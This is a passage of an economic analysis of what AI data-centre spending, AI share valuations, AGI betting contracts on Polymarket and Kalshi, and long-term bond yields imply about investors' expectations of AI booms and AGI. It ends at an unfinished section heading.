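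The calculation below rearranges that formula, but it does not appear in their paper. Suppose that no boom has happened yet, that the companies saw no chance of one before the spending began, and that they now think one may come next year. The bracket must then explain the whole 2.69-fold rise in capital:

[1 − p + p × e^(2ξ/3)]^(3/2) = 2.69

p = (2.69^(2/3) − 1) ÷ (e^(2ξ/3) − 1) = 0.93 ÷ (e^(2ξ/3) − 1)

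| Log size of the expected boom | Productivity multiplied by | Probability next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | about 100% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 33% |
| 3 | 20 | 15% |
| 5 | 148 | 3.5% |

The first row is close to the original estimate because a company that is certain of a boom next year buys as much as one that has just had it. The other rows fit the spending equally well. An executive who is sure of a 2.7-fold improvement would order the same number of data centres as one who sees a 3.5% chance of a 148-fold improvement, so the spending alone does not show how likely the firms think a large improvement is.

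The estimate also varies by company. For a boom of log size 2, the same method gives about 21% for Amazon and 84% for Oracle, based on their separate results of 2.0 and 6.1.

A mixture of the two explanations can also account for the spending. If AI productivity has already risen to 1.9 times its original level and the companies see a 50% chance of another boom of the same size next year, they again want 2.7 times their original capital. Wachter and Wachter admit in their slides that they conflate the size of a boom with its probability, and that some of the spending probably anticipates future booms. In the paper, they expect a correction to make the first boom "somewhat" smaller. In this example, the first boom shrinks from 2.7 times to 1.9 times, which roughly halves the increase in productivity, from 170% to 90%.

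In the model, companies that buy too many data centres can turn them back into cash at cost, less depreciation. Real companies would struggle to find a buyer if the boom failed to arrive, so they would need a higher probability than these estimates before they built as much. The probabilities can also only describe beliefs about the near future, because a 33% chance of a 7.4-fold boom every year would mean that expected productivity triples annually, which would make any company in the AI sector worth an infinite amount.

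### The coin flips

Wachter and Wachter introduce further booms only after 2027. They assume a 50% chance that another 2.7-fold boom comes in 2029 and, independently, a 50% chance that one comes in 2030. (In their notation the window is 2028–2029, since p in one year is the probability of a boom in the next.) Companies are supposed not to see this coming while they spend in 2024–2027. Two independent coin flips produce three scenarios:

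| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI sector's share of output | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

The gains apply once companies have had time to add all the capital they want. Wachter and Wachter describe them as gains by 2030, although their introduction gives a figure of about 40% for the singularity scenario rather than 58%.

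They chose 50% because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at that probability. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that "nobody knows" whether AI will have another boom, and that a coin flip is the best way to model not knowing. She limited the window to two years because many forecasts run to the early 2030s, and because the economy in the model would explode if the probability stayed that high forever.

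A coin flip each year is only one way to represent ignorance about future booms. Over two years, it gives a 75% chance of at least one more boom. Someone equally ignorant could flip one coin for the whole two years, which would give a 50% chance, or about 29% a year. Ignorance is no reason to prefer either method.

The choice greatly affects the results. With 50% a year, the average gain in GDP across the three scenarios is about 26%, and more than half of that comes from the singularity scenario. Teddy Downey, who interviewed Jessica Wachter for The Capitol Forum, suggested that 30% might be more reasonable. That would give the scenarios probabilities of 49%, 42% and 9%, and an average gain of about 16%. With 10% a year, the average gain would be 8.5%. All three choices fit the 2024–2027 spending equally well, because the size of the first boom does not depend on them.

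Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, reaches a similar view. It recommends the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and treats the other two as unlikely "tail" scenarios because they depend on the assumed 50% chances. Preferring the moderate scenario is sensible, since it needs the fewest assumptions beyond the spending itself. But the other two have a combined probability of 75% in the paper, so treating them as unlikely means rejecting the assumed 50% chances.

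The probabilities in the table also add up to 100% without any scenario in which the first boom turns out to be an illusion. Jessica Wachter thinks an outcome worse than the moderate scenario is unlikely but possible. An investor would want a probability for that outcome, because the companies would lose most of their money in it.

### Four percent a year after 2030

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer a probability from share prices. In May 2026 the dividends of companies in the S&P 500 were 1.06% of the index's price. They assume that shareholders require a return of about 8% after inflation, made up of a 2.7% yield on 30-year TIPS, which are US Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and 5% for the risk of owning shares. In a standard valuation formula, the required return equals the dividend yield plus the expected growth of dividends. Dividends must therefore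 grow by about 7% a year over the long run. If AI booms provide all of this growth, then

p × (2.69 − 1) = 0.07, so p ≈ 4%

At 4% a year, the chance of at least one boom in the twenty years after 2030 is about 56%.

Small changes to the assumptions greatly affect this result. The next table varies them one at a time, starting from the unrounded growth rate of 6.6%. Again, this arithmetic is not in the paper.

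| Assumption | Yearly probability of a boom |
|---|---|
| As in the paper, without rounding | 3.9% |
| Shareholders require 4% for risk instead of 5% | 3.3% |
| Ordinary growth provides 2.5 points of the 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Each boom multiplies productivity by 5.0 | 1.7% |
| Each boom multiplies productivity by 2.2 | 5.4% |
| Only a third of the index benefits from booms, and the rest grows at 2.5% | about 9% |

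The assumption about ordinary growth is the hardest to defend. Dividends grew before generative AI, and Wachter and Wachter assume 2.5% ordinary growth when they calculate the effect of AI on interest rates. The last row corrects an error in the opposite direction. Wachter and Wachter apply the growth of the whole stock market to the AI sector alone, although most of the index consists of other companies. If those companies grow slowly, the AI sector has to grow much faster to make up the difference. At about 9% a year, expected growth in the AI sector reaches the 15% return that the paper requires on AI capital, and the model breaks down because the sector's value becomes infinite.

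Share prices, like capex, can at most identify the probability of a boom multiplied by its size, so a likely small boom and an unlikely large one could produce the same dividend yield. The 5% risk premium is also an assumption, and if shareholders accept a lower one, today's prices imply less expected growth.

The calculation is circular in one respect. Wachter and Wachter derived the 4% from dividend growth of about 7% a year, so multiplying the 4% by the size of the boom gives back the same 7%. They report this figure as expected long-term growth, and Windfall Trust presents it as something the model implies. It is also the growth rate of the AI sector, which the whole economy approaches only once that sector produces nearly all output. In the moderate scenario, the expected gain in GDP by 2050 is 30% in total, and 44% of the simulated paths have no boom after 2030.

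### Why the singularity scenario is not AGI

In this paper, a "singularity" means that both coins came up heads. In other writing about AI, the word usually means a point after which machines improve themselves so quickly that nobody can predict what follows. In the paper's singularity, AI productivity has risen about 20-fold over three booms, but the AI sector still produces only 39% of output. The other 61% comes from a sector whose productivity AI has not changed, because the model has no spillovers between the two sectors.

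The model does not measure what AI can do. A boom could come from cheaper chips or from better software that falls well short of AGI. AGI could also exist in a laboratory in 2029 without raising anyone's output by 2030, and the economy might then still look like the moderate scenario. So neither the 25% for the singularity scenario nor the 75% for at least one further boom is a probability of AGI.

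The scenarios also fall short of the usual test for transformative AI, which is a tenfold increase in the growth rate. A gain of 58% over seven years adds a little under 7 percentage points to yearly growth. That would be extraordinary, but it would bring growth to less than four times a normal rate of 2.5%. In the scenario that Wachter and Wachter call "transformative", growth roughly doubles.

Wachter and Wachter compare their scenarios with forecasts from AI executives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners and 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He now expects this in about 2028. Wachter and Wachter treat this as equivalent to adding 300 million workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion a year together. That is 22 times what the AI sector produces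 in their model at the end of 2027, and reaching it would take roughly three more booms. The singularity scenario has only two, so they place Amodei's forecast about one boom beyond it.

In the model, his forecast therefore has no chance of coming true by 2030 and only a 1% chance by 2031, because two coin flips must succeed before the 4% yearly probability applies. But where the forecast falls in the model depends heavily on the figure of 300 million workers, which Wachter and Wachter supplied. With 30 million workers, the extra output would be about $5 trillion, and less than one further boom would be enough to reach it.

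Their comparison with Elon Musk's forecast of hundreds of gigawatts of new AI computing in space every year is just as sensitive to the price per gigawatt. The singularity scenario has $12.8 trillion of AI capital. At their price of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, that buys about 1,000 gigawatts, which roughly matches Musk's forecast. At $40 billion, the high estimate they cite from Van Nieuwerburgh, it buys only 320.

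*The biggest bet in history*, a forum post that uses the paper's spending figures, claims that the five companies really believe in AGI soon, an inference Wachter and Wachter do not make. The post argues that the companies can earn enough only if AGI arrives and the best models stay ahead of cheap competitors, or if governments ban the freely available models that would push prices down. It accepts that in the second case the companies could earn enough without AI transforming the economy. This also happens in the moderate scenario of Wachter and Wachter's model, where no further boom follows the first, AI produces 8% of output, and the spending through 2027 still earns its required return.

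## What share prices and AGI betting contracts imply

Wachter and Wachter derive their figure of 4% a year from the dividend yield by assuming how much reward shareholders want for bearing risk. Any estimate based on a price needs an assumption of this kind, because a price reflects both how likely investors think an outcome is and how much they would value money if it happened.

Suppose investors think AGI has a 10% chance, and a contract pays $1 if it arrives. If AGI would cost them their wages, they might value a dollar twice as much in that outcome as in the other. Ignoring interest, they would pay

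(0.10 × 2) ÷ (0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1) = 18 cents

If investors believe AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by a given date, the price of a contract that pays $1 if it does also depends on how much they would value a dollar in that outcome. If they would value it twice as much as they would without AGI, the price would be about 18 cents. If AGI would make everyone rich, they might value it only half as much, and the price would be about 5 cents. Economists call the 18% or the 5% a risk-neutral probability, meaning the belief that would explain the price if investors valued a dollar equally in every outcome.

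An observer has to infer investors' beliefs from the price. If a contract that pays $1 when AGI arrives trades at 18 cents, and the observer doesn't know whether AGI would double or halve the value of a dollar to investors, the probability they assign to AGI could be anywhere from 10% to 31%.

### AI shares as insurance

Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, applies this idea to AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a typical household that earns wages and owns shares, and a separate group that owns private AI businesses. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", which here means a sudden jump in AI productivity that makes the economy richer but the household poorer. With Chen's numbers:

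- Total consumption rises by 50%.
- The household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).
- Listed AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Their dividends become 3.2 times as large, while those of other companies become 1.2 times as large.

The household is risk-averse and values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much after a 25% fall in consumption. AI shares pay the most when the household needs the money, so it will pay more for them than their expected dividends justify, as homeowners do for fire insurance.

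In Chen's model, if the yearly chance of a singularity is 0.1%, AI shares cost 10.4 times their annual dividends and other shares cost 9.8 times theirs. At 0.5%, the figures are 15.5 and 11.1. At 1%, they are 26.5 and 13.3, so AI shares are twice as expensive relative to dividends. Chen also allows for a singularity that kills everyone, which would make AI shares worthless as insurance. If a fifth of singularities do so, the AI figure at 1% falls to 20.5.

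The premium depends on incomplete markets, meaning that people cannot insure against every risk they face. The household can buy listed AI shares but not founders' stakes, private laboratories or companies that do not exist yet. If it could buy those too, it would share in the gains from a singularity and most of the premium would disappear. The next table keeps the yearly chance at 1% and changes only what happens to the household. The first row is Chen's, and the other two apply the paper's equations to cases Chen does not calculate.

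| Household's consumption after a singularity | AI shares, price ÷ dividends | Other shares, price ÷ dividends | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 25% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| Does not change | 11.8 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| Rises by 50% (full insurance) | 9.1 | 8.8 | 1.04 |

The same belief can thus double the relative price of AI shares or barely affect it. In the last row, AI shares are slightly cheaper than the 9.5 times dividends they would sell for if a singularity were impossible, because a household that may soon be rich has less reason to save. A credible promise to tax AI owners and compensate everyone else would also lower AI share prices in the model, even if beliefs about AI stayed the same.

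Chen assumes the 1% rather than estimating it. The paper loosely compares the premium with the NASDAQ, a technology-heavy share index that has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Chen accepts that the NASDAQ includes much besides AI and that higher earnings explain part of its rise. The price levels don't match either, since the S&P 500 trades at about 94 times dividends, a yield of 1.06%. The results are also very sensitive to the size of the event. If a singularity multiplied output by ten but halved the household's consumption, even a 0.5% yearly chance of it would make AI shares so valuable as a hedge that they would have no finite price.

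AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen says the proposition about whether households would block AI development is incorrect as written, but the share prices do not depend on it. The paper's short formula for AI shares is unreliable for trying other numbers. At a 1% chance, it gives 76 instead of 26.5 because it ignores how each singularity leaves less room for the next.

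It is unclear how many people buy AI shares as insurance. Wealthy people own most shares and depend less on wages than Chen's household does, so they probably need less protection. But the model shows that high AI valuations could come from fear of a small risk.

### Whether valuations show disbelief

Other writers have used valuations to argue that investors do not expect AGI, as Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did in an appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (2023). Such arguments usually assume that AGI would make its suppliers enormously valuable, so investors who expected it would already have bid up their shares.

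Valuations have since risen a great deal. In March 2026, a market tracking Anthropic's value put it at about $550 billion, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets. By early November, traders in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* thought the company would most likely be worth between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion when it went public. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI had raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

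These valuations need not reflect a belief in AGI, since rapid sales growth alone may have raised them by making the businesses more valuable even without it. The break-even formula also works for shares, with the price in place of the cost. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.7 trillion. If it would be worth $1.2 trillion without AGI and $20 trillion with it, the implied probability is 2.7%. If it would be worth $0.5 trillion without AGI and $5 trillion with it, the implied probability is 27%. These are risk-neutral probabilities, which treat a dollar as equally valuable to investors with or without AGI. If AGI might either halve or double the value of a dollar, investors' actual belief could be anywhere from about 1% to 42% across these two examples.

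Another argument, common in online forums, is that investors would not pay such a high price for Nvidia's shares unless they thought an AI that could do all white-collar work was far away. Nvidia designs chips and pays manufacturers such as TSMC to make them. Such an AI could presumably design chips as well, and Nvidia would lose its advantage.

Together, the two arguments would mean that no share price could ever show that investors expect AGI, since both low and high valuations of AI suppliers would count as evidence that they don't. The argument about Nvidia also leaves out the profits the company can make before AI takes over chip design. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports quarterly revenue for Nvidia of $96 billion, up 106% in a year, and a forecast of $108 billion for the next quarter. An investor who expected AI to design the best chips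 from 2032 could still pay a high price for Nvidia shares because of the profits until then. Nvidia might also do well afterwards, since it has invested in other AI companies.

On 6 September 2026, Huang declared that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had achieved AGI. Roytburg reports that on the next trading day CoreWeave rose 15% and the investment company SoftBank rose 2%, while Nvidia fell 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, noted that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained, and that Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead after about a year. The gains may therefore reflect OpenAI's position among the laboratories more than any change in how likely investors thought AGI was. Nvidia's fall is also hard to interpret, because investors may have thought Huang was wrong, already expected AGI, or doubted that Nvidia would profit from it.

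Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that shares "are a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things". OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so investors could not buy a direct stake in either on the stock market. Competition could keep both companies' profits modest, as it did for Uber and Lyft. Fear of a catastrophe could drive investors out of shares. Faster growth could also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today, so Nvidia's shares could fall even if AGI increased its earnings.

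Anthropic's listing will help with the first of these problems. It will also provide a rough test of Chen's theory. If Chen is right, other AI shares should lose some of their value as insurance once the public can buy shares in a leading laboratory itself.

### Contracts that pay on an announcement

A betting contract with a fixed payoff avoids the question of which companies would profit from AGI. Polymarket and Kalshi are the two largest real-money exchanges for such contracts. Metaculus, which writers often quote alongside them, is not a market because it takes no bets. The AGI contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi pay when a company announces AGI, and none of the rules below defines the term.

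| Contract | "Yes" pays $1 if | Price of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or its official representative announces that it has created AGI by 31 December 2026 | 14¢ (18 May 2026), 12¢ (3 June 2026) |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by the deadline | Before 2027: 15¢; before 2028: 26¢; before 2030: 44¢ (3 April 2026) |
| Kalshi, any company | A company officially announces that it has achieved AGI by the deadline | Before 2029: 64¢; before 2030: 71¢; before 2031: 73¢ (8 June 2026) |

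The Polymarket prices come from two sites that track its contracts, Orrery (*OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, 2026) and ClearMarket (*Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, 2026). The Kalshi prices come from two pages by the digital wallet Solflare (*When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?*). All of these prices predate Astra.

Polymarket relies mainly on official information from OpenAI but also accepts a consensus of credible reporting. ClearMarket gives the rules a C for clarity, partly because they do not cover conflicts between these sources. Holders of the UMA cryptocurrency token settle disputes. Kalshi relies on OpenAI alone for its OpenAI contract. Kalshi's any-company contract requires an explicit statement that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI"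 do not count.

Huang's post about Astra would probably not trigger any of these contracts, because he does not speak for OpenAI and was not claiming the achievement for Nvidia. In March, however, he said "We've achieved AGI" (Fortune, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, 2026). A payout could depend on whether "we" meant Nvidia or the whole industry. He also defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, which is much narrower than doing most economically valuable work. A company could trigger a "yes" payout by adopting an easy definition, or it could achieve AGI and stay silent to avoid attracting regulators. The probability of an announcement may therefore be higher or lower than the probability of AGI.

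Prices also depend on how many companies a contract covers. Kalshi's prices before 2030 are 44 cents for OpenAI and 71 cents for any company. Although the prices were recorded two months apart, the difference suggests that traders saw a substantial chance that another company would make the claim and OpenAI would not. The 64-cent price for a claim by any company before 2029 is easy to misquote as a 64% chance of AGI.

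### Small bets and long waits

The Polymarket price is based on very little trading. Traders had exchanged $68,800 by 18 May, including only $10 in the previous day, and about $78,000 by 3 June. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists 50 entries from about three days in May. Of these, 36 were for less than $20, and one account made 16 of them. The equivalent contract for 2025 attracted $358,000 from 1,000 traders, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, and "yes" ended at a tenth of a cent.

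People bet far more on other questions. The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported that bets on the latest OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in a week in late 2025. Kalshi and Polymarket users had bet more than $1.4 billion on the November 2026 American midterm elections before they took place, according to The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test*.

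In a market this small, even a trader who is sure the price is wrong has little reason to correct it. On 18 May the orders waiting on both sides of the Polymarket contract totaled $9,100. A trader who thought the true probability was 5%, and who could spend that whole amount on "no" at 86 cents, would expect a profit of about $950 before research costs. The actual profit would be lower, because the trader's own purchases would raise the price of "no". A few enthusiasts can therefore keep the contract's price too high for months.

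This may explain why the price hardly moved. The Information reported that the two exchanges put the chance of an OpenAI announcement in 2026 at 11% to 15%. By June 2026 five months had passed without one, yet Polymarket's price was still 12 cents. If the price reflected beliefs, traders had raised their estimate from roughly 13% a year to about 20% a year. They may have, but it may also be that few people bothered to sell.

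Lost interest matters most for contracts with distant deadlines. On Kalshi, a "yes" contract for an announcement before 2031 costs 73 cents. Assuming again that safe investments earn 4% a year and stakes earn no interest, a buyer of "yes" can expect to beat a safe investment only if they think the probability is above 87%. A buyer of "no", who pays 27 cents, must think it is below 68%. Anyone whose estimate lies between 68% and 87% does better with the safe investment, so the contract attracts only people with stronger views.

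Waiting costs also distort comparisons between deadlines. Taken at face value, Kalshi's prices for an announcement by any company imply a 33% yearly chance until the end of 2028, then 19% in 2029 and 7% in 2030 if nobody has made one by then. There is no obvious reason for such a sharp fall. Allowing for 4% interest changes the three figures to 38%, 37% and 31% for buyers of "yes", so most of the apparent fall may come from the cost of waiting.

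The people best placed to correct these prices work at the laboratories, but Kalshi bars anyone with material non-public information from trading its any-company contract. The Information reports that companies are rushing to stop employees from betting on what they know.

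## What long-term interest rates imply

Far more money depends on the price of US government bonds than on any AGI betting contract, and the bonds' owners don't have to pick the winning company or wait for an announcement. In a forum post of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed reading investors' beliefs about AI from these bonds. (Halperin is the economist who later complained to Roytburg about shares.)

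Chow and colleagues argue that people who expect to be either very rich or dead have little reason to save. If many investors expected transformative AI, lenders would demand more interest, and long-term real interest rates would be high. Rates were not high at the end of 2022, when 30-year TIPS yielded 1.6%. That yield had been below zero in March, and in autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or the bond market was badly wrong.

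### Why riches and extinction both raise rates

Suppose a woman consumes $50,000 this year and is certain to consume $100,000 next year. If doubling her consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to her, she will lend a dollar today only if she gets two back, which is an interest rate of 100%. Now suppose instead her consumption will stay the same, but AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone within the year. She has only an 80% chance of being alive to use the repayment, so she wants $1.25 back for each dollar she lends, an interest rate of 25%.

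The general formula is known to economists as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + m + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, m is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. Chow and colleagues include m in ρ, which has the same effect.

The academic version of the post, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), covers two cases, one in which aligned transformative AI raises world economic growth above 30% a year and one in which unaligned AI causes human extinction. With impatience of 1% and γ equal to 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Real rates had never exceeded 5% in the data Chow and colleagues examined.

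The 31% applies only if investors are certain of the boom. It also depends on γ, for which economists use values from about 0.5 to 5.

### What a 20% chance does to a bond

Consider a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. At a yield of 2% it costs about $55. If investors come to think that humanity has a 20% chance of dying out before then, they will pay 20% less, or about $44. The yield rises by

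−ln(0.8) ÷ 30 = 0.0074, or 0.74 percentage points

Other news can easily hide a change of this size. The yield on 30-year TIPS rose by more than twice as much between March and December 2022.

A 20% chance of explosive growth has almost the same effect on bond yields as a 20% chance of extinction. Suppose there is a 20% chance that annual growth jumps from 2% to 30% after ten years and stays there. If it did, people would be so rich by year 30 that an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to them. This possibility would lower the value of a 30-year bond by about 20% and raise its yield by about 0.74 percentage points. Putting expected growth straight into the formula would give a rise of 3.7 points, which is five times too much. The formula overstates the rise because bond prices reflect risk-neutral probabilities, which give very little weight to outcomes in which an extra dollar is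 worth almost nothing.

The next table applies the same calculation to other probabilities. It assumes that AGI, if it arrives, brings either extinction or enough wealth to make an extra dollar nearly worthless by the time the bond pays.

| Chance of extinction or extreme wealth before the bond pays | Rise in a 30-year yield (points) | Rise in a 10-year yield (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.5 |
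| 20% | 0.74 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 80% | 5.4 | 16.1 |

The 10-year yield is much more informative about near-term AGI. It was also 1.6% at the end of 2022. Even if all of that had been compensation for AI, investors would have given AGI only about a 15% chance within ten years. This supports Chow and colleagues' claim that the market was rejecting the shortest forecasts, of ten years or less. But the 10-year yield had been below −1% that March, and if it would have stayed at −1% without AI, the chance could have been as high as 23%.

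AGI that raised economic growth only modestly would barely affect bond yields. A 20% chance that growth rises from 2% to 3% after ten years would raise the 30-year yield by about 0.12 percentage points. AGI that spread slowly through the economy could have a similarly small effect on growth for years, so low rates are much weaker evidence against AGI than against imminent transformative AI.

Chow and colleagues point out that anyone who thinks the market is wrong can borrow cheaply or bet that rates will rise, and they estimate that about $1 trillion is at stake in US government bonds alone. But the bet on rates pays only if other investors change their minds in time, so a trader who correctly predicts extinction makes no profit if nobody else believes it until the end.

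### Growth and interest rates in the past

Most earlier studies estimated real interest rates by subtracting expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. They usually estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which can be a poor guide to what investors expect. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds where they could. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, years with higher real rates tended to precede decades of faster growth.

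They also compared real rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years, from a survey covering 89 countries. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected GDP growth went with a real rate 0.60 points higher. In a larger sample, where they estimated real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, the difference was 0.19 points. Expected growth accounted for between a fifth and just over a quarter of the variation in real rates in the first sample and about 1% in the second.

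Interest rate levels are hard to compare across countries, partly because some governments are more likely to default, so Chow and colleagues put more trust in changes in rates. When expected GDP growth rose by one percentage point over five years, real rates rose by 0.40 points in the first sample and 0.89 in the second. Expected growth explained at most 10% of these changes in rates. The average estimate of γ across all their regressions was 0.53. With that value, if 30% growth were certain, the real rate would be about 17% rather than 31%, still far above any rate in the data.

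The direction of the relationship between expected growth and long-term interest rates is reasonably clear, but the evidence comes from small changes in expected growth, whereas transformative AI would raise growth by 28 percentage points. To limit the influence of unreliable observations, Chow and colleagues excluded cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though they report that including them mostly gives similar results.

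A correlation also does not show that growth expectations cause higher rates. The 2023 draft has a heading for a test based on patent announcements but no results. The three economists do claim causation in the abstract of a December 2024 version, which Climateer Investing (2025) reposted. Other researchers, often using short-term rates, have found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Over a few years, rates can instead affect growth, because a central bank slows the economy when it raises interest rates.

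Evidence about extinction is scarcer, and most of it concerns the risk of one's own death. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Studies of nuclear fear during the Cold War should be closer to the AI case, but the 2023 post and paper describe them differently. The post reports that people who feared nuclear war saved less. The paper cites two kinds of American evidence that link greater fear with more saving, and a comparison of 19 rich countries that points to less. Nuclear war may also be a poor model for extinction, because many people would expect to survive it and need their savings afterwards.

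### When growth would not raise rates

Expected growth raises interest rates only if the people who expect it also expect an extra dollar to matter less to them later. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". It might bring goods that nobody can buy today. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2045 has a good reason to save for it, however rich she will be by then. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could stop growth from raising interest rates. The same could happen if people care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours and AI enriches everyone equally.

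Uncertainty also encourages saving. In a common version of the formula, it lowers the real rate by γ²/2 times the variance of consumption growth. With γ equal to 2, raising the standard deviation of yearly growth from 2 to 5 percentage points lowers the real rate by 0.42 points, enough to offset the effect of 0.21 points of extra expected growth.

The 2023 post treats inequality as a lesser concern. If AI enriched only a small elite, everyone else would still want to save, but the elite would own most of the wealth, so their preferences would mainly determine bond prices. Chow and colleagues also doubt that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everybody. The first argument relies on the assumption that the people who get rich from AI also determine bond prices. In some later work that drops this assumption, interest rates fall.

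None of these exceptions applies to extinction, which should raise rates in every model that Chow and colleagues considered.

### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates doesn't show whether bond investors pay attention to AI. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for a bond-market reaction to the release of new AI models. The July 2026 version of their study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (first posted in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*), covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a model, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025.

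Under Chow and colleagues' theory, evidence of rapid progress should push yields up. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields instead fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after a model release. The fall mostly began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Outside experts had early access to some of the models, so news may have leaked.

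Andrews and Farboodi then used a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus to judge which releases were good news about the pace of progress. The question asks when a single system will pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell substantially around the 17, while the changes around the 13 were small enough to be due to chance.

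Two main tests checked whether the falls in yields could be due to chance. The first chose random dates within each year, 5,000 times, and counted how often yields moved as much around those dates as around the releases. The second kept the spacing between releases but shifted all the dates earlier or later by up to 199 trading days. This requires yield data from well after the last release, so the second test leaves out releases after 7 July 2025. The table gives p-values, corrected for testing many bonds at once. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect.

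| Releases | Trading days before and after | Random dates | Moved dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved closer | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Forecast moved closer | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved away | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Forecast moved away | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The usual threshold for statistical significance is p < 0.05. The good-news result is significant in both tests in the shorter window but in only one in the longer window, and the result for all releases together is weaker. A third test ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then compared the two rankings. They agree well over 15 days (p = 0.003) but hardly at all over 30 days (p = 0.441).

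The finding does not depend on any single release, although removing certain sets of two or three release dates makes it statistically insignificant. For long-term bonds, it also holds after Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. More than half of the release dates fall in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. Each window also covers fifteen trading days on either side of a release, and during those six weeks some other event could move both bond yields and the Metaculus forecast.

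*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) uses three-day windows around AI releases to study estimates of the neutral rate, which is the short-term real interest rate once temporary disturbances have passed. Across all the releases in the first half of the 2020s, four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also found a fall, but theirs was more than 0.1 points for a typical release. Perhaps the news leaks out before a three-day window opens, or Andrews and Farboodi's longer windows also pick up events unrelated to AI.

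### From disbelief to attention

Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 working paper covered releases from 2023 and 2024 and also found that yields fell. They interpreted the fall using a simple model in which one typical investor sets bond prices. In that model, lower yields mean that investors expect less growth or think an extreme outcome is less likely. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question "No".

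The 2026 version covers more releases and adds the Metaculus comparison. Andrews and Farboodi now think that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves bonds with no direct connection to AI. They no longer make a firm claim about what investors have concluded.

The simple model requires very large changes in belief. Under this model, each release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and an economy so rich that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability.

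The second figure is hard to believe. A yearly probability that fell by 2.93 points must have started at 2.93% or more, which amounts to at least a 59% chance over 30 years. By the Ramsey rule, that alone would have put the 30-year real yield near 3% in late 2022, when it was 1.6%. The first figure would have eliminated most of the growth that people normally expect. A test in the paper also rules out changes in extreme outcomes as the only cause. Such changes would move the prices of ordinary Treasuries and TIPS by the same proportion, but ordinary long-term Treasuries gained more around releases, perhaps because investors came to expect less inflation.

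### Other reasons for yields to fall

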